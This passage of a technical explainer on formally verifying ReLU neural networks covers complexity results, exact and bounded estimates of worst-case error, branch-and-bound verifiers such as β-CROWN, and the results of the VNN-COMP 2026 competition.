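to lie between 0 and ε. But for small ε this expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the construction does not exclude that input. Requiring the expression to equal ε would leave only x = 0 and x = 1.

The other error was in the hint used to confirm a counterexample quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself, but did not show that its coordinates can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. A linear program can then determine whether any input with that pattern violates the property. Their argument also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing the pattern, because all the patterns can be checked in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded.

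The problem stays hard for very simple networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for properties of the form g(x) ≤ t. The problem also stays hard in general when every weight and bias receives a small random change. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier then has a polynomial average running time for every original network. The networks in his proof have safety margins that grow with their size, so the noise almost never changes the correct answer.

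These theorems concern the worst networks, not typical trained ones. The number of inputs also limits how many patterns can occur. In one of Soltanalian's experiments, the networks have three inputs and one layer of 32 ReLUs, which gives more than four billion conceivable patterns. But the maximum always lies at a point where three planes meet, and each plane is either a face of the box or a boundary where a ReLU switches, so checking 8,436 combinations of planes is enough. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which helps to explain why exact methods work on them. For one of the rules about aircraft straight ahead, Reluplex needed an average of about 1,240 splits per network, although there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

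### Exact adversarial accuracy on handwritten digits

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues used a mixed-integer verifier to determine, for the first time, exactly how many test images of handwritten digits have an adversarial input within a given ε. Earlier work could only bound this number, from below with attacks and from above with relaxations. The table shows four classifiers with the same architecture, each trained on certified bounds for its own ε. The percentages include images that the classifier mislabels even without a change.

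| ε | Errors found by gradient search | Exact error | Earlier certified upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.1, the error found by gradient search was close to the exact error. At ε = 0.4, the search missed adversarial inputs for almost 10% of the test images, and the earlier proofs failed to certify another 13.5% that were robust. The search was most likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial input was close to the edge of the box.

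The time per image depended more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Of two classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs each, the one trained on certified bounds had an average of 121 unstable neurons at ε = 0.1 and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the one trained on adversarial inputs had 546 and took 136 seconds. The largest network, a classifier of small colour photographs, had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, using a box with a half-width of 8/255. Training on certified bounds had reduced this network's accuracy so much that it mislabelled 73% of the unaltered photographs.

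The verifier also measured how much relaxations underestimate robustness. On small networks with no special training, the largest ε that the best relaxation could certify was less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial input. On the same task, the verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although the Reluplex times came from another group's experiments.

A time limit removes much of the advantage of completeness. In one network with 500 ReLUs, an average of 298 were unstable, and the solver could not settle many images within its 1,200-second limit. A relaxation designed for that network had already proved 372 of those images robust. Verifiers now use mixed-integer solving more selectively. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, uses it for smaller networks and otherwise splits the problem and uses bounds that are faster to compute.

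### What each method returns

The table compares the two bounding methods, each run once over the whole input region, with gradient search and the two exact methods. Its entries apply when the region contains at least one input that satisfies the property, as a robustness box normally does, and the exact methods have enough time to finish.

| Method | If the property is true | If the property is false | Cost |
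|---|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | a proof if the bounds are tight enough, otherwise "unknown" | "unknown" | about two ordinary runs of the network |
| Linear bounds | a proof more often than with intervals, otherwise "unknown" | "unknown" | up to the square of the depth times the cube of the width |
| Gradient search | no counterexample, which proves nothing | a counterexample if the search succeeds | one run and one gradient per step |
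| Mixed-integer solving | a proof, and the maximum error if requested | a counterexample, and the maximum error if requested | exponential in the number of unstable neurons at worst |
| Exact sets | a proof, and the whole reachable set | every counterexample | the number of sets can double at each unstable neuron |

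## Why the computed bound is not the maximum error

Exact verifiers can compute the maximum error M*, but they may need exponential time. Faster methods limit it from one side only. A search finds an input where g takes some value v, and abstract interpretation returns an upper bound U. Together they give

v ≤ M* ≤ U.

For the example network, gradient search finds an output of 1 and DeepPoly's upper bound is 1.5, so 1 ≤ M* ≤ 1.5.

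### What the two ends leave open

The bound U is at most U − v above M*, and the search result v is at most U − v below it. Here U − v is 0.5, but this width alone does not determine how much of the 0.5 is error in U and how much is error in v. The table compares three networks from earlier sections on the unit square, with one gradient search from (0.2, 0.4) for each.

| Network | Search result v | True maximum M* | DeepPoly's bound U |
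|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6·ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.1 |

For the example network, the search finds the maximum and the bound is too high. For 0.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the bound is exact, but the ReLU is off at the starting point, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. For the network with the weight 0.6, the search result is below the maximum and the bound is above it. An engineer who sees only v and U cannot tell which of these cases applies.

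The upper bound alone is even less informative, because convex relaxations can have arbitrarily large errors. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose most extreme steering angle provably lies between −40 and 80 degrees. That range is probably too wide to show that the car is safe.

The distinction also matters in training because, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, training on adversarial inputs minimises a lower estimate of the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper one. Lowering U gives a stronger guarantee on the worst-case loss, whereas lowering v may only make the bad inputs harder for that search to find. Researchers have broken several published defences with new attacks.

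### Bisection with a complete verifier

A complete verifier answers only yes or no, but an engineer can use it to find M* to any desired accuracy:

1. Start with v and U, and let c be the midpoint between them.
2. Run the verifier on the property g(x) ≤ c.
3. If it proves the property, lower U to c. If it returns a counterexample, raise v to the value of g there.
4. Repeat until U − v is small enough.

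For the example network, the first property, y ≤ 1.25, is true, so M* lies in [1, 1.25]. The next call proves y ≤ 1.125. Each call halves the interval, so nine calls reduce its width from 0.5 to 0.5/2⁹, just under 0.001. In general, reducing the width from w to δ takes at most log₂(w/δ) calls, rounded up.

A counterexample can remove more than half of the interval. For the network with the weight 0.6, the interval starts at [0.6, 1.1] and the first property is y ≤ 0.85. If the verifier returns the input (0.9, 0), which gives an output of 0.9, the new interval is [0.9, 1.1].

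Verifiers can also run in parallel. Three could test y ≤ 1.125, y ≤ 1.25 and y ≤ 1.375 at the same time, which cuts the interval to a quarter of its width. Five such rounds replace the nine calls.

The interval for the example network never closes completely, because U stays slightly above 1. Strong and colleagues note that the procedure always ends if the computer stores the endpoints as floating-point numbers, but may run forever with real numbers. In practice, the engineer chooses a tolerance.

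The later calls tend to be harder. A proof of y ≤ 1.25 succeeds even if the verifier's bounds are 0.25 too high, but a proof of y ≤ 1.001 fails if they are more than 0.001 too high. The calls also repeat much of the work, since each one analyses the same network on the same region.

Bisection fails with an incomplete verifier. A single DeepPoly pass over the unit square proves y ≤ c if c is at least 1.5 and returns "unknown" for every smaller c, so the first call, for y ≤ 1.25, moves neither end of the interval. An engineer who treated "unknown" as "false" would raise the lower end to 1.25, then to 1.375, and after nine calls would wrongly conclude that M* lies between 1.499 and 1.5. The nine calls would only have located the bound that DeepPoly computed in one pass.

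### Optimising directly

Strong and colleagues show how to convert several types of verifier into optimisers that find M* in a single run. A mixed-integer solver only needs g as its objective. A tool that computes exact reachable sets can solve one linear program for each convex piece of the set and take the largest result. This may take less work than checking a property, which can require several linear programs per piece if the property has several inequalities.

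Their own tool, MarabouOpt, extends Marabou, which implements the Reluplex algorithm. Marabou stops at the first counterexample, whereas MarabouOpt records the best value so far and continues:

1. Relax every ReLU that is not yet fixed on or off, and maximise g with a linear program. The result is an upper bound for this part of the problem.
2. If the bound is no higher than the best value so far, discard the part.
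3. If the network actually attains the bound at the input the program returned, record that value as the best so far.
4. Otherwise, choose a ReLU and create two smaller parts, one with it on and one with it off.

The relaxation that Strong's group describes has no chord. For the example network it requires only that 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≥ z₂, so the first linear program returns 2, with x₂ = h₂ = 1. The network outputs only 1 there, so MarabouOpt splits the problem into two cases. With the ReLU off, y = x₂, and the network attains the maximum of 1 at (0, 1). With the ReLU on, y = x₁, which is also at most 1, so MarabouOpt discards this case and has proved that M* = 1.

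Strong's group compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, and with bisection that used Marabou as the verifier and a tolerance of 0.0001. Each solver had two hours per problem on one processor. Some problems used networks that take a 16 × 8 pixel picture and estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The solvers had to find the largest estimate over a box of pictures. For ACAS Xu, they had to find the largest margin by which a wrong piece of advice can beat the expected one. The remaining problems asked for the smallest change to an input that causes an error. The table gives the number of problems each solver solved and, in brackets, its average time on them.

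| Task | Problems | MIPVerify | Bisection | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiway, largest output | 180 | 180 (18 s) | 120 (169 s) | 126 (49 s) |
| ACAS Xu, largest output | 180 | 90 (13 s) | 82 (1,310 s) | 97 (638 s) |
| ACAS Xu, smallest change | 225 | 138 (2,178 s) | 123 (4,103 s) | 174 (1,301 s) |
| Digits, smallest change | 200 | 61 (1,625 s) | 29 (1,838 s) | 14 (944 s) |

The averages leave out unsolved problems, so a solver that fails on the hard ones can look fast. On the digits, MarabouOpt had the lowest average time but solved the fewest problems.

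Direct optimisation solved more problems than bisection in three of the four groups. In the fourth, the digits, bisection solved twice as many, which Strong and colleagues call surprising but do not explain. Part of the reason may be that their bisection starts with a box of half the permitted size, so it never has to analyse the full box if the smaller one contains an adversarial input.

The three solvers together settled 522 of the 785 problems, even though the largest network had only 800 ReLUs. These experiments were run before Marabou used DeepPoly bounds, so the solving times are a poor guide to the speed of current tools.

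For the problems about the largest output, the group also ran three gradient-based searches, each with a median time below 0.4 seconds. The searches often came close to the true maximum but fell well short on some problems, and only the exact solvers showed which ones.

### The smallest perturbation that breaks a property

An engineer can also fix the threshold c and ask how far an input must move before the network violates the property. Write ε* for this smallest perturbation of an input x₀, measured by the coordinate that changes most. A proof for the box of half-width r around x₀ shows that ε* is at least r. A counterexample at distance d shows that ε* is at most d. So an analysis and an attack again give one limit each:

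r ≤ ε* ≤ d.

For the example network, take x₀ = (0.5, 0.5) and the property y ≤ 0.9. On a box of half-width ε, the larger input can reach 0.5 + ε, so ε* is 0.4. DeepPoly cannot prove the property that far out. The input z₂ of the unstable ReLU ranges over [−2ε, 2ε], so the chord is h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + ε. This gives

y ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + ε ≤ 0.5 + 2ε,

which is at most 0.9 only if ε is at most 0.2. The counterexample (0.95, 0.2) is at distance 0.45, because its first coordinate differs from 0.5 by 0.45 and its second by only 0.3. The two results together show that 0.2 ≤ ε* ≤ 0.45.

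A complete verifier can also narrow this interval by bisection, because a property that fails on a box fails on every box that contains it. Finding ε* this way for a whole test set takes many verifier calls per image, whereas the exact error rates that Tjeng and colleagues computed for a fixed ε need only one yes-or-no answer per image.

Measured gaps are about as large as the one in this example. In Tjeng's tests, the best certified radius was less than half of ε*, and in Salman's tests, attacks succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius.

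The exact value also varies greatly between images. For one digit classifier, Strong and colleagues found an image with ε* = 0.001 and another with ε* = 0.048. The larger value is about 12 brightness steps of an 8-bit image. The smaller one is about a quarter of a step, so the adversarial input is a valid real-valued input to the network but can't be stored as an 8-bit image.

### Why no fast method guarantees a good estimate

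Bisection and direct optimisation both depend on exact verification, which is NP-complete. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove that approximating the maximum, M*, within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within even a factor of 1,000 of M* for every network.

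For deeper networks, a short argument shows why. Add one ReLU to the output to get

g′ = ReLU(g − c).

If g(x) ≤ c on the whole region, the maximum of g′ is 0. Otherwise it is positive. An estimate within a fixed factor of this maximum is 0 exactly when the maximum is 0, so computing it would decide whether the property holds, however large the factor is.

In the example network with c = 1.2, DeepPoly's bound of 1.5 on y gives a bound of 0.3 on ReLU(y − 1.2). The true maximum is 0, so the bound is not within any constant factor of it. The barrier theorems for convex relaxations hold whether or not P = NP, but they apply only to those relaxations. The result by Froese and colleagues applies to every polynomial-time method if P ≠ NP.

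Limiting the number of inputs makes the maximum easier to find, but the computation can still grow quickly with the size of the network. A network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each has at most on the order of nᴸᵈ affine pieces, and a simple algorithm can find the maximum by checking them all. With one hidden layer and five inputs, doubling the number of neurons can multiply the number of pieces by 32. Froese and colleagues show that this algorithm is essentially optimal in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables.

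The hard cases don't seem to depend only on finely tuned weights that never occur by chance. Soltanalian's theorem rules out a guarantee for exact verification like the one for the simplex method, which takes exponential time in the worst case but is fast on average after small random changes to the problem.

His proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum on the unit box is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. For 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 if all of them can be true and at most 180 if no more than 90% can. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard. A threshold of 190 is at least 10 away from the maximum in both cases. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias shifts the output by no more than about 5.4 on average, even at the worst input. Both the margin and this limit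 grow in proportion to m, so noise of the same size rarely changes which side of the threshold the maximum is on for larger networks either.

The theorem assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms, and it lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added.

### Any counterexample or the worst one

To refute a property, a verifier can stop at the first counterexample. In the example network, the input (0.92, 0.1) gives an output of 0.92, which disproves y ≤ 0.9, although the output can reach 1. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) compares such early-exit verifiers with optimal verifiers, which return an input where the violation is largest. The paper uses both to repair networks. In each round, the verifier finds a counterexample, and an optimiser changes the weights until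 the network satisfies the property at that input and all earlier counterexamples.

In one of their examples, whether the repair ever ends can depend on which counterexamples the verifier returns. The model θ − x must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and the repair must keep |θ| as small as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, an optimal verifier returns x = 1, the optimiser sets θ to 1, and the repair is complete. An early-exit verifier might instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises θ only as far as the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2 and the repair never ends.

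Boetius and colleagues prove that repair with the worst counterexamples always ends for linear models and for single ReLU neurons, given suitable properties. They leave the question open for whole networks on bounded regions.

In their experiments, the optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds to repair a digit classifier and ACAS Xu networks. But finding the worst counterexample took so long that repair with the early-exit verifier was faster in most cases. Gradient search found counterexamples for the digit classifier about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier, and some of them had larger violations. The experiments therefore showed no practical drawback to stopping at the first counterexample, although using the worst one is better in theory. An engineer who needs to know how severe an error can be still has to compute M*.

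### A certified error bound for a learned function

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a similar loop of verification and retraining to certify a network's accuracy. Their network V approximates a function V* whose sign shows which states a physical system can reach. The function V* solves a differential equation, and training makes V satisfy that equation approximately. If V differs from the known values at the final time T by at most ε₁, and fails to satisfy the equation by at most ε₂ anywhere, then

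|V(t, x) − V*(t, x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

The test system is an object moving along a line from t = 0 to T = 1, with its acceleration as the control. The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons with sine activations instead of ReLUs. To check the two error limits, Solanki and colleagues use dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, rather than abstract interpretation. They assign 5% of the total bound to ε₁ and 95% to ε₂, so a total of 0.30 means ε₁ = 0.015 and ε₂ = 0.285. After each proof, they lower the total by 10%.

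| Total bound | Training before the check | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

Further training did not reduce the errors enough to certify 0.2187, so the final certified bound is 0.243. Each successful proof took about twice as long as the one before, although the network also changed after the first proof.

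The last two rows suggest that the tightest bound this method could certify for the final network lies between 0.2187 and 0.243. The upper end is proved, but the lower end is less certain because dReal allows a small tolerance in the solutions it returns, so the last counterexample may be spurious. Checking the error limits directly at that counterexample would show whether it is real.

Even the tightest such bound could be far above the largest actual difference between V and V*. The formula assumes that V fails to satisfy the equation by the full ε₂ at every moment, and Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the bounds conservative. They do not compare V with V* directly, so their result gives no lower bound on the largest difference.

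How much 0.243 matters in practice depends on the scale of V, and the paper gives two scales. The system starts inside a circle where x₁² + x₂² − R² is at most 0. The text sets R² = 0.5, for a radius of about 0.71, but the plot's caption gives a radius of 0.25. To be certain of covering every reachable state, the group has to include all states where V is at most 0.243 instead of 0. Applied to the circle's formula, that change would increase a radius of 0.71 to 0.86, but would more than double a radius of 0.25, to 0.55.

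## Branch and bound: splitting until the bounds decide

A single DeepPoly pass over the unit square gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the example network's output y, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 1.2. The proof succeeds if the verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each one, because bounds are usually tighter on smaller parts. Branch and bound keeps splitting and bounding until it has decided every part or found a counterexample. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) proposed it as a common framework for verifiers that came from optimisation, software verification and machine learning, and the leading tools still use it.

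### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of undecided parts, which at first contains only the whole input region. To check g(x) ≤ c, it does the following:

1. If the list is empty, report that the property holds. Otherwise, take a part from the list.
2. Search the part for a counterexample, for instance with gradient search. If an input gives g(x) > c, return it and stop.
3. Compute an upper bound on g over the part. If the bound is at most c, drop the part and go back to step 1.
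4. Otherwise, split the part into two smaller ones that together cover it, add both to the list, and go back to step 1.

The search finds counterexamples. If the list is empty, the bounds have proved the property, because the dropped parts together cover the whole region and g is at most c on each of them.

Splitting also helps the search. In the network 0.6·ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a gradient search from (0.2, 0.4) stops at an output of 0.6. If the verifier splits the square along the diagonal, a search inside the part with x₁ ≥ x₂ climbs to (1, 0), where the output is 1.

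### Splitting on a ReLU

In the example network, the verifier can split on the sign of z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the input of the only unstable ReLU. As in the exact methods, y is then x₁ in one part and x₂ in the other. This one split lowers the upper bound on y from 1.5 to its exact maximum, 1, which proves y ≤ 1.2.

*Learning to Split* (2025) describes the procedure as a tree. The root is the original problem, and each split divides a part into two children, one with the chosen ReLU on and one with it off. The tree can have a leaf for every on/off pattern, but it is usually much smaller because the verifier stops splitting a part once its bound is good enough. The tree's size also depends on which ReLU the verifier splits first.

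This method is complete if the verifier accounts for the conditions the splits impose. Once every ReLU in a part is fixed, a linear program can determine whether the property holds there, even if every gradient search has failed.

### Splitting the input region

The verifier can instead cut the unit square into smaller boxes. Suppose each box has sides of width w. In a box [a, a + w]² on the diagonal, z₂ ranges over [−w, w], so the chord is h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.5w. This gives

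y ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5w ≤ a + w + w/2.

The bound is largest in the top right corner, where a + w = 1, so the bound for the whole square is 1 + w/2. This proves y ≤ 1.2 when w is at most 0.4, so a grid of nine boxes with w = 1/3 is enough.

Branch and bound needs fewer boxes because it cuts only the undecided ones. The table shows one possible run that cuts one side at a time.

| Box | Upper bound on y | Next step |
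|---|---|---|
| whole square | 1.5 | cut at x₁ = 0.5 |
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 1.17 | proved |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 1.33 | cut at x₂ = 0.5 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 1 | proved |
| x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 1.25 | cut at x₁ = 0.75 |
| 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.75, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 1.08 | proved |
| x₁ ≥ 0.75, x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 1.17 | proved |

The saving grows as the property gets tighter. To prove y ≤ 1.001, a uniform grid needs w ≤ 0.002, which means 250,000 boxes, while a verifier that repeatedly quarters only the undecided box in the corner needs 28.

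However, no number of boxes gives a bound of exactly 1. The box at the corner (1, 1) always contains a piece of the diagonal, where the chord lies above the ReLU, so its bound stays above 1. A verifier that only splits boxes and uses these bounds would therefore run forever without proving that y ≤ 1, even though it is true. A single split on the ReLU proves it, because that split follows the diagonal.

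Splitting the input region still has an advantage in networks with few inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) found it highly effective on small problems of this kind, and explains that a smaller box tightens the bounds in every layer, whereas a split on a ReLU may do nothing for the layers before it. In an image, one cut narrows the range of a single pixel value among hundreds or thousands and hardly changes the bounds. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) both recommend splitting on ReLUs for problems with this many inputs.

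### Charon and δ-completeness

Charon alternates gradient search with abstract interpretation and splits the input region. It has to choose an abstract domain for each box and where to cut the box if the proof fails. Anderson and colleagues considered good rules for these choices too hard to write by hand, so they trained a policy to choose.

The policy receives four numbers: the distance from the centre of the box to the best point the search found, the margin at that point, the size of the gradient there, and the average side length of the box. It then chooses between intervals and zonotopes, and sets how many separate shapes the analysis may keep before joining them. It also chooses whether to cut the box along its longest side or along the input with the most influence on the output, and places the cut somewhere between the centre of the box and the best point.

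Anderson and colleagues trained the policy on only 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network, then used it on image classifiers. Their verifier, Charon, solved 2.6 times as many of the test problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

A small example in the paper shows how the choices work together. A network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, and the property is that it returns class 1 everywhere on the square [0.3, 0.7]². Zonotopes cannot prove the property on the whole square. After a cut at x₁ = 0.5, they can prove it on the left half but not on the right. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0.42 gives a lower box where intervals can prove the property and an upper box where zonotopes can.

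Charon is certain to stop only if it accepts any point where the margin is at most a small tolerance δ. Anderson and colleagues prove that it then stops, assuming that every cut shrinks the box by at least a fixed factor and that the computed output set shrinks in proportion to the box. After enough cuts, the margin varies by less than δ over the computed set. If the best point in the box has a margin of at most δ, Charon returns that point. Otherwise, every margin in the computed set is positive and the proof succeeds.

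This guarantee is called δ-completeness. When Charon reports a proof, the property is true. When it returns a point, the network either violates the property there or comes within δ of doing so. A smaller δ makes these near misses rarer but generally requires smaller boxes.

### Split constraints in linear bounds

After a split on a ReLU, each part of the input region is no longer a box. In the example network, the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ cuts the square down to a triangle. CROWN and DeepPoly compute their final bounds by substituting the limits of the input box, so they ignore the triangle's diagonal side. A linear programming solver can use that constraint, but is much slower.

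The diagonal side can matter, as changing one sign in the example network shows:

y = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is 2x₂ − x₁. Over the whole square, this expression reaches its maximum of 2 at (0, 1), which lies outside the triangle where x₁ ≥ x₂. Inside the triangle, the maximum is 1. A verifier that ignores the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂ therefore cannot prove y ≤ 1.2 on this part, even though no unstable neuron is left to split.

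Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the constraint into the bound itself. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative in the triangle, adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0 cannot lower the expression there:

y ≤ 2x₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂).

The verifier can now maximise the right-hand side over the whole square and still have a valid bound for the triangle. With β = 0, the bound is 2, as before. With β = 0.5 it is 1.5, and with β = 1 the right-hand side is simply x₂, which gives the exact maximum of 1. With β = 3 the bound is back to 2, which is loose but still correct. (In a network this small, the verifier could have obtained 1 without splitting by using the lower line h₂ ≥ 0. Larger networks usually offer no such shortcut.)

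In a larger network, each split ReLU has its own β, and the verifier adds its term when back-substitution reaches that neuron. The verifier then improves all the β values with a few steps of gradient descent on the upper bound. It can stop at any time, because any non-negative values give a sound bound. It adjusts the slopes α of the ReLUs' lower lines in the same way, which is why the tool built on this method is called α,β-CROWN.

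The same terms reveal parts that contain no inputs at all. Suppose another split requires x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5, which contradicts x₁ ≥ x₂. Adding β times each constraint gives

β(x₁ − x₂) + β(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) = −0.5β,

so the upper bound falls without limit as β grows, and the verifier can discard the part. Plain CROWN can't detect such contradictions. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete, whereas plain CROWN needs help from a linear programming solver.

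With the best α and β, the bound equals that of a linear program with the same constraints and the same bounds on earlier layers. β-CROWN can make the bound tighter than this by improving those earlier bounds. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplications and gradients, so a GPU can process many parts at once.

The table shows the effect on 100 properties of a small colour-photograph classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing the next ReLU to split. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB computes actual bounds for the few best candidates.

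| Bounds and splitting rule | Average time | Average number of branches | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN handled about 2,250 branches per second and the linear programming verifier about 0.4. The linear programming figures come from that verifier's developers, so some of the difference may be due to hardware. The better splitting rule more than halved the number of branches.

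If the verifier runs out of time, the largest upper bound on any part is still a sound upper bound for the whole region, and usually a better one than a single pass gives. On a small convolutional digit classifier, a single pass proved 15.8% of the images robust. Splitting with β-CROWN raised this to 72.7% and took an average of 7 seconds per image. Attacks succeeded on enough of the remaining images to show that no sound verifier could exceed 73.2%. A verifier that splits is not bound by the convex relaxation barrier, which limits a single pass over the region.

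Later versions of α,β-CROWN also add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that the network satisfies but its relaxation does not. The inequality h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which made the bound on the example network exact, is one of these.

### The 2026 competition

The best recent comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP 2026, whose results Ladner and colleagues report. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chose whether its machine had a GPU.

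A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and an incorrect result lost 150. A timeout, an error or an answer of "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers then scaled each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 points, which gave small benchmarks the same weight as large ones. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, but scored zero because of the penalties for its 86 incorrect results.

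The table gives the results of the regular track. Incorrect results include missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Main methods | Score | Violations found | Proofs | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, splitting | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | several kinds of bounds, splitting | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, splitting | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
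| NeuralSAT | constraint solving with abstraction | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | linear bounds, splitting | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | star sets, gradient search | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | gradient search, linear bounds | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | abstract bounds, splitting | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
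| nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | intervals, splitting | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. It also solved all 245 instances of the extended track, which consisted of benchmarks that fewer than half the teams had voted for. Its team had proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, but the tool also did well on the others. Vibecheck came close behind. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

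Agate's score is weak evidence about its method, because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox samples the network, estimates the range of its outputs from the inside, and reports that a property holds if this range contains no violation. Its 204 proofs are therefore not proofs in the sense used here, and its developer describes them as unsound.

### What splitting adds

SuperSimple is a verifier that does no splitting. It runs a gradient search, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that gradient search finds most counterexamples, while most proofs need more than one pass of bounds.

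Several factors confound the comparison. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, so it may have run out of time on large networks. The organisers credit it with only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. It returned 14 incorrect results, all on a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks. SafeNLP accounted for 662 of its 1,007 violations, and without that benchmark it found 66% as many violations as α,β-CROWN and 24% as many proofs.

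The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude instances that plain CROWN could prove in a single pass. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining instances, but it found all 33 violations that α,β-CROWN found on CIFAR-100 and 35 of the 38 on TinyImageNet.

The ACAS Xu networks allow a fairer comparison because they have only 300 ReLUs each, so the lack of a GPU should matter less. SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 violations on them but only 54 of the 139 proofs. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, however, it found 120 of the 121 proofs, so splitting was hardly necessary.

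Gradient search does much worse on networks built to have counterexamples it is unlikely to find. SoundnessBench contains such networks. SuperSimple found none of these counterexamples, whereas α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Instances that remain unsolved

α,β-CROWN left 209 instances of the regular track unsolved. All but four belong to the seven benchmarks in the table, which all involve images.

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Unsolved |
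|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 152 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 200 | 177 | 23 |
| Classifiers with certified training | 60 | 38 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 6 |

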